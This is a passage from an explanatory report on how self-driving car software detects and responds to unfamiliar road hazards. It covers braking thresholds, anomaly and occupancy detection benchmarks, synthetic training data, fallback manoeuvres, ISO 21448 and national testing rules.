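A hundred times as much data cuts the chance to about a sixth. The data soon covers the common situations in the list, and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Adding a fifth, even rarer group would make the chance fall more slowly still.

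The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same mix as the recorded ones. Neither is quite true on the road. Thousands of images from one traffic jam are not independent, and the mix changes when a company enters a new city or a new kind of scooter becomes popular. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type, because finer distinctions produce more types seen only once. If a classifier sorts the objects, it may put a new one under a familiar label, and then the developer doesn't count it as a new type.

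Even with independent encounters, the estimate can be wrong by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an upper bound that requires no knowledge of how common the types are:

upper bound = estimate + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / *N*)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the true value is above the bound. For 500 single sightings in a million encounters and a risk of 5 percent, the bound is about 0.56 percent, 11 times the estimate. The developer would need about 100 million encounters to reduce the added margin to 0.05 percentage points.

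The true value may be much closer to the estimate than this worst-case bound suggests. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that the estimate works well when rare types remain fairly common as a group, but can fail when each type is much rarer than the one before. Road situations probably fit the first case.

Software also may not learn to handle a situation from seeing it once, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that have occurred fewer than some minimum number of times. If a detector needs 50 examples of an overturned lorry, a developer with three should still count it as a gap. Many new situations are harmless, though. An unusual statue beside the road may confuse the classifier without affecting the drive.

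### When braking is worthwhile

Whether a car should brake depends on the probability of a collision and on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the car will hit something unless it brakes, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Braking is therefore worthwhile when

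*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. The formula assumes that braking would prevent the collision and that someone can measure the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm on the same scale. If braking would only soften the impact, its benefit is smaller and the threshold is higher.

The next table uses invented figures for a detector that faces 100 real hazards in a million road situations. It lists harm in multiples of the harm from one false alarm.

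| Brakes when the collision probability exceeds | Hazards missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss is 1,000 times worse | Total cost if a miss is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 40 | 20 | 40,020 | 4,020 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 500 | 10,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 percent | 2 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,200 |

Moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms. To reduce both, the developer needs a better detector, which could come from better training data, another sensor or more time to observe the object.

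The formula also helps explain why driver assistance brakes so rarely. If designers assume the driver will catch 99 percent of the hazards the software misses, they treat a miss as only a hundredth as harmful. A ratio of 1,000 becomes 10, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. If complacent drivers actually catch only 90 percent, the ratio should be 100 and the threshold about 1 percent. The software would then brake too rarely because its designers had overestimated the driver.

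### What the most likely label leaves out

Suppose an object beside the lane has the original scores of 4, 1 and 0. A vehicle or bicycle there would stay out of the car's path, but a pedestrian would have a 10 percent chance of stepping into it. The object has a 4.7 percent probability of being a pedestrian, so the probability of a collision is 4.7 percent × 10 percent, or 0.47 percent. That is well above the 0.1 percent threshold, so the car should brake. But if the software passes only the most likely label, "vehicle", to the planner, the planner calculates a collision probability of zero and the car doesn't brake.

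Passing on all the percentages helps only if they are realistic. With the doubled scores, which are overconfident, the share for "pedestrian" is 0.25 percent and the collision probability is about 0.025 percent. That is below the threshold, so the car does not brake, even though the label is the same as with the original scores.

According to Ivanovic and colleagues, path-prediction software typically receives only the most likely type for each object. In the Lyft data, that type changed at least once for 2.1 percent of the objects. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3 percent of these cases, so most of the changes were not momentary.

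Ivanovic and colleagues built a forecasting model that uses the classifier's percentages for every class. In the Tokyo data, the classifier's first choice was right for 96.8 percent of objects, and the right label was among its top three for 99.2 percent. When the first choice was wrong, the second or third was right about three-quarters of the time. The model improved forecasts when the labels were uncertain. It was not expected to gain much on the Lyft data, where the percentages were nearly always close to 0 or 100. These tests measured forecast accuracy, so they don't show how many crashes the model would prevent.

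### What a car should do with "unknown"

An "unknown" label helps only if the planner has a suitable response to it, and Uber's planner in Tempe had none. A useful rule would have the planner project the unknown object's path from its measured movement, allow for a wide range of other paths, and slow the car if any likely path crossed the car's own.

Designers can also train the classifier to be cautious. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to choose. With these rewards, choosing a label has a higher expected reward than declining only if the label is more than 80 percent likely to be right. As inputs became less familiar, the models' predictions tended to move towards values that favoured declining.

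That depends on the mix of training examples. With ten equally common types, a blind guess has an expected reward of −3.5, so declining is better. In the Tokyo data, always answering "car" would be right 82 percent of the time and have an expected reward of about +0.1, so the system would fall back on calling an unfamiliar object a car. A larger penalty for wrong labels would correct this. A moving car also can't decline to act, because keeping its speed is a choice that may cause harm.

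### Why needless braking is dangerous

At a threshold of 0.1 percent, a car would brake for many harmless objects. Among objects right at the threshold, 999 out of 1,000 stops would be needless. Vassilev and colleagues list such "phantom braking" among the critical errors that wrong detections can cause. Phantom braking raises the risk of rear-end collisions, and a driver who experiences it several times may switch the system off.

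The estimated harm of a false alarm must include these dangers. Suppose one in 50 needless hard stops in dense traffic causes a rear-end crash that is half as bad as the collision the car was trying to avoid. A false alarm then does, on average, a hundredth as much harm as a miss, and the threshold for braking rises to about 1 percent. On an empty road the same stop causes little more than discomfort, so a much lower threshold makes sense. A car that monitors the traffic behind it could adjust its threshold to match.

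The car can also respond gradually. Easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so a much smaller probability of collision can justify it. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to observe the object and shortens the car's stopping distance.

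## Attempts to handle what was not in the data

A car can slow down for an unfamiliar object only if its software detects it. Engineers have tried to detect such objects without a label by flagging whatever looks unusual, generating the missing training examples, and having the software reason about the scene. They have also tried to limit the harm when the software is wrong.

### Finding filled space without naming it

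Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether something fills each one. The planner can then steer around filled voxels whatever they contain. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) lists overturned vehicles, fallen rubble and construction overhangs as hazards whose shape a grid can represent without assigning them a predefined type. The side of a semitrailer would appear as a long row of filled voxels with empty space below. In principle, this addresses the problem in the crashes at Williston, Delray Beach and Mountain View, where the cars' software was not built to recognise what lay ahead.

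The network still learns from examples which image patterns mean that a space is filled. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows a scene with a piece of clothing, which fits none of the object types on the model's list. An older model marked only a few scattered voxels as filled where the clothing was. An unfamiliar object can therefore be partly missing from the grid, as well as mislabeled.

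Their own method compares each voxel with what is typical of the type the model assigned to it, and flags poor matches. On SemanticKITTI, a standard set of road scenes, the better of its two versions scored 46.75 percent for overlap between the space it predicted to be filled and the space that was actually filled. This score is the volume the two share divided by the volume that either one covers. The test includes space hidden from the camera, so the score does not mean that the model misses half of all obstacles.

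The results for unfamiliar objects were weak. On 578 images with real anomalies, the method had a 62 percent chance of scoring a random unfamiliar voxel as more unusual than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50 percent. On one set of artificial anomalies, the figure was 47 percent. The same group's earlier method, described in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), scored 65 percent on the real anomalies, so the newer method did not improve on every measure.

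According to *VoxSAOR* (2026), most occupancy models give one answer per voxel, whether or not the image supports it. The paper adds an estimate of uncertainty, without which the planner cannot distinguish a clear view of an empty road from a guess that the road is empty.

The main practical objection is false braking. Steam, spray and a drifting plastic bag can all fill voxels, so a car that brakes for every filled voxel in its path will brake for them too. If the car first checks what the object is, it depends on a classifier again.

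### Flagging what looks unusual

Road-anomaly detectors score each pixel by how badly it fits every known type. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses large image models that others have trained, and learns what their internal measurements usually look like for each of 19 types, such as road, car and person. A pixel whose measurements are improbable under all 19 gets a high anomaly score. A second model groups pixels into whole objects, so that a crate gets one score instead of thousands.

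Researchers often report the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection, which is the share of ordinary pixels the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones. The other common measure, average precision, is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds. The table gives results for SAFe trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

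| Test | Average precision (percent) | False-positive rate at 95 percent detection (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ObstacleTrack, small obstacles on the road | 95.5 | 0.04 |
| ISSU, road obstacles, static subset | 93.8 | 1.7 |
| ISSU, road anomalies, static subset | 32.1 | 16.9 |
| ISSU, road anomalies, temporal subset | 28.7 | 20.4 |

The problem looks solved in the first row but not in the last two, and much depends on which pixels are scored. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested another leading method on Lost and Found, a set of 1,203 images with small obstacles on the road. Under the usual rules, which ignore everything beyond the road area, average precision was 87.46 percent and the false-positive rate was 1.81 percent. Scoring the whole image cut average precision to 0.20 percent and raised the false-positive rate to 70.49 percent. In an image of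 2.1 million pixels, that is about 1.5 million wrongly flagged pixels.

A car could ignore anomalies off the road, but it would need to know where the road is, which is hard at a diversion like the one at Tongling. It would also ignore a person about to step off the kerb.

Delić and colleagues suppress some false alarms by lowering the score of anything that another model identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. On a version of Lost and Found, combining this with the grouping of pixels raised average precision from 60.4 to 81.3 percent. But the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection rose from 2.5 to 11 percent, so detecting the last few obstacles, which matter most for safety, produced more false alarms.

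Delay is another objection. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process an image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 70 mph travels about 240 metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues ran their method at 75 images per second on a small computer suited to vehicles, but the images were only 640 pixels wide. At that size, its average precision on railway scenes was 39.5 percent. The 87 percent result came from images more than three times as wide, so they have not shown that the method can reach that accuracy at 75 images per second.

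Other detectors judge the whole image to catch familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Schmidt and colleagues measured how far an image's average features lay from those of the Cityscapes training images. At 95 percent detection, the false-positive rate was below 1 percent for a collection of bad-weather images and for two driving datasets from elsewhere. For Cityscapes images with artificial fog, the rate was 62 to 64 percent. The fogged images show the same streets through the same camera as the training data, so the detector may have detected new places and cameras more easily than bad weather.

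Thick fog was much easier to detect than light fog and caused more errors in labelling familiar objects. But light fog could still interfere with detecting unfamiliar objects. On the Lost and Found dataset, adding light fog raised one anomaly detector's false-positive rate from 26 to 45 percent, while the fog itself went almost undetected. A second detector was unaffected.

### Manufacturing the missing examples

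A developer with no recordings of an overturned lorry at night can build the scene in a simulator, paste a lorry into a real photograph, or have an image generator add one. The software records where it placed the object, so labelling takes little work. This approach works best for rare combinations of familiar things. For example, a simulator could show the stopped car in Philadelphia from many angles, in different light and behind different kinds of vehicle.

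Realistic images take more work. In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues used a generator to add 26 kinds of anomaly, including furniture and animals, to real street scenes. Three people checked more than 30,000 images for poor quality, implausible placement and objects that were not anomalous, and the team kept 1,000. These images were for testing, but a developer who generates training scenes has to do the same checking.

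Success on artificial scenes may not carry over to real ones. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares methods on two tests. Methods trained on examples of objects from outside the driving data did best on the test made by pasting objects into street photographs. On the more realistic test, a method without such training had higher average precision than all of them. A network can learn to spot signs of pasting that real obstacles lack, such as a sharp edge or mismatched lighting.

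Engineers can only simulate scenes they have thought of, and an image generator trained on ordinary road scenes may draw unusual ones badly. Waymo tests its software extensively in simulation, but its cars still entered closed freeway lanes after a fix meant to prevent this.

### Reasoning about the scene in words

Vision-language models learn from very large collections of images and text, most of which have nothing to do with driving. These collections may include thousands of mattresses and canoes that no road dataset contains. A driving version takes in camera images, often generates a short description or explanation ("workers are closing this lane"), and then produces a path. Developers hope that the model's general knowledge will make up for missing road examples.

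Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, published in 2025, works this way. Nvidia reported up to 12 percent better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a comparable model that produced only a path, and a response time of 99 milliseconds in a car. A car at 70 mph travels about 3 metres in that time, so the delay need not rule the approach out. But better accuracy here means that the planned path was closer to a reference path, which does not show that the model would reduce deaths.

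Language has also helped anomaly detectors, which do not drive the car. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a 6.4-point gain in a measure of precision over an earlier detector on one road-anomaly benchmark. However, language models can describe things that are not there. A sensible explanation also does not prove that the model chose its path for that reason, and a car could output "the lane is closed" and still drive into that lane.

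Written rules are easier to check. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) adds a layer of logical rules to a vision system. Under one rule, if several vehicles change lanes at the same place and no junction explains it, a hidden obstacle is probably blocking the lane. Another rule infers a red light from cross traffic. All the tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator.

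With the rules always switched on, the system detected a stopped vehicle in 100 percent of frames, compared with 23 to 93 percent for vision alone. This result is weak evidence of the system's accuracy, because every frame contained an obstruction and every recording contained the collective lane change that the rule is designed to detect. The test therefore could not measure false alarms on an unobstructed road.

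A harder test used animals that the vision system had never seen in training. The software applied the rules only when its uncertainty was high. It detected 29 percent of the animals in one simulated town and 33 percent in another, with no false alarms, while vision alone detected none. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always trigger the rules when an animal was present.

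Human drivers use the same kind of clue. In both of the 2024 Ford crashes, a car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicle just before the Ford hit it. But the rule requires at least two vehicles to make the same move within 20 seconds, and the published accounts mention only one in each crash. A rule that responded to a single swerve might have helped in these crashes, but it would also respond to ordinary overtaking.

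### From a benchmark score to fewer crashes

None of these studies measured crashes. To prevent a crash, a car has to detect the object early enough, keep tracking it and pass that information to a planner that is permitted to brake. The Uber car in Tempe had been detecting Elaine Herzberg for 5.6 seconds when it hit her, so a higher detection score alone would not have saved her.

Standard detection scores ignore how fast an object is moving, how close it is and how badly a collision would hurt someone. A detector that misses a parked car in a side street can score the same as one that misses a child in front of the bumper. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting where every object will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus a tenth. If an undetected object could come dangerously close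 in that time, the score falls with the severity of the likely injury, reaching zero if death is probable. This reflects danger on the road better than standard scores do, but it does not measure whether the car would have responded correctly.

Benchmarks also contain far more hazards than ordinary roads do. Suppose a detector examines 25 images a second and wrongly triggers hard braking on one in every 100,000. The car would stop needlessly about every 67 minutes. Requiring five alarms in a row would prevent many of these stops, but it would delay braking by nearly 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 5 metres. To measure this trade-off, a developer would have to test the whole car over long stretches of ordinary road.

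### Limiting the harm from a wrong answer

An independent braking layer has its own sensors and software. Its task is much simpler than the main system's because it only has to brake if something is about to be in the way. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash suggests how much such a layer can do. Its value depends on how often it fails in the same situations as the main system. Suppose the main system misses one hazard in 1,000 and the braking layer misses one in 10. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same hazard one time in 10,000. But if a fifth of the main system's misses happen in conditions that also blind the braking layer, such as low sun shining into both systems' cameras, both miss about one hazard in 3,600.

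Some designers give this second system formal rules on safe distances. The best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines how far a car must stay from others given their speeds and braking. Volk and colleagues note that such rules cannot guarantee safety if the car has not detected the vehicle ahead. The second system can also brake when there is no hazard.

A fallback manoeuvre brings the car to a safer state, usually a stop, when the automation fails or leaves its operational design domain. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition. The car might pull onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane if it cannot reach one. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the manoeuvre should normally not require braking harder than 4 m/s². Stopping from 70 mph at that rate takes about 8 seconds and 122 metres, so the manoeuvre works much better for a failing sensor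 than for an obstacle 60 metres ahead.

The place where the car stops can also be dangerous. The two Fords hit vehicles that were standing in traffic lanes, and the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to leave a traffic lane. A good fallback therefore needs several options and a way to choose between them, and that choice depends on detecting the surroundings correctly. The fallback also starts only if the software detects a problem, so it does not start when the software assigns a wrong label with high confidence.

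Companies can reduce the number of unfamiliar situations by limiting the conditions in which their cars operate, even if the software cannot recognise those situations. They can exclude motorways, night driving or heavy rain, or cap the speed so that the car can stop within the distance it sees reliably. These limits make the service less useful. Geographic limits are easy to enforce, but enforcing weather limits requires a detector like the one that missed light fog. Unfamiliar situations can also arise within the limits. Uber's car was operating in permitted conditions when it crashed, on a route its fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

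Driver monitoring applies only where a person is supposed to watch the road. By the formula given earlier, monitoring that raises the share of software errors drivers catch from 90 to 95 percent halves the crashes, just as halving the errors would. But a camera can confirm only that the driver's eyes point at the road, not that a tired or drunk driver would react. Drivers who get too many false warnings may also look for ways around the system.

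### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with danger from a system that works as designed, which it calls the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers a working camera that cannot recognise the side of a trailer, for example, while a broken brake sensor falls under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

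| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles the scenario safely | The developer knows that the car may cause harm |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has identified the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has identified the scenario, and the car may cause harm |

Developers have to make both groups of hazards, known and unknown, small enough. For known hazards, engineers identify the conditions that trigger them, such as glare or an unusual outline. They then change the design or restrict the system's use, and test the result against each condition. They search for unknown hazards by driving long distances on public roads, varying simulated scenes at random, and studying crashes and near misses. Once they discover a hazard, it joins the known group and they can work on it.

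Under the standard, the developer sets criteria for acceptable risk before release, derives testing targets from them, and provides evidence that the remaining risk meets the criteria. The developer also monitors for new hazards once the cars are in use. The standard sets no universal figure for acceptable risk, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels.

To show with 95 percent confidence that unknown hazards cause harm less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles without any such harm, by the formula used earlier for deaths. A major software update can make much of that evidence out of date.

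Most of the hazards in the fatal crashes were known, or should have been. Uber's safety drivers had encountered jaywalkers, Tesla's suppliers knew that emergency braking did not cover crossing traffic, and Ford had chosen its 65 mph limit. The first half of the standard's method would have applied to all three without a search for unknown hazards.

### What regulators ask for before a road test

Regulators can test only for hazards that someone has thought of. For unknown situations, the rules therefore mostly cover how a company looks for hazards and what the car does when it cannot handle a situation.

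The United States has largely left the decision to test to companies and states. In 2019 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety assessments before tests on public roads. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case, its structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. California requires a permit, and its rules have long required companies to certify that they have tested the car in controlled conditions resembling those it will meet on the road. Such a test can confirm that a car handles the hazards the company chose to include, but it is much weaker evidence that the car can handle others.

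In the European Union, member states decide whether to permit road tests. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles applies later, when a manufacturer seeks approval for a type of vehicle. The approval authority then tests the vehicle and audits the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer must address reasonably foreseeable scenarios. These include a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it is less clear whether they include a person thrown into the vehicle's path from the next lane.

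Britain lets companies test self-driving cars without special approval if a safety driver is present and the vehicle and driver obey ordinary traffic law. A government code of practice advises companies to prepare a safety case first. For later authorisation, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers. This standard can cover situations that nobody listed, because an assessor can ask what such a driver would have done, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

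China's 2021 national rules for road trials require more testing in advance. A company must test the vehicle thoroughly in a closed area, and an approved outside organisation must test it on a set list of tasks, including responding to obstacles and pedestrians. The outside test prevents companies from relying entirely on their own judgement, but the fixed list gives them a reason to prepare for exactly those tasks.
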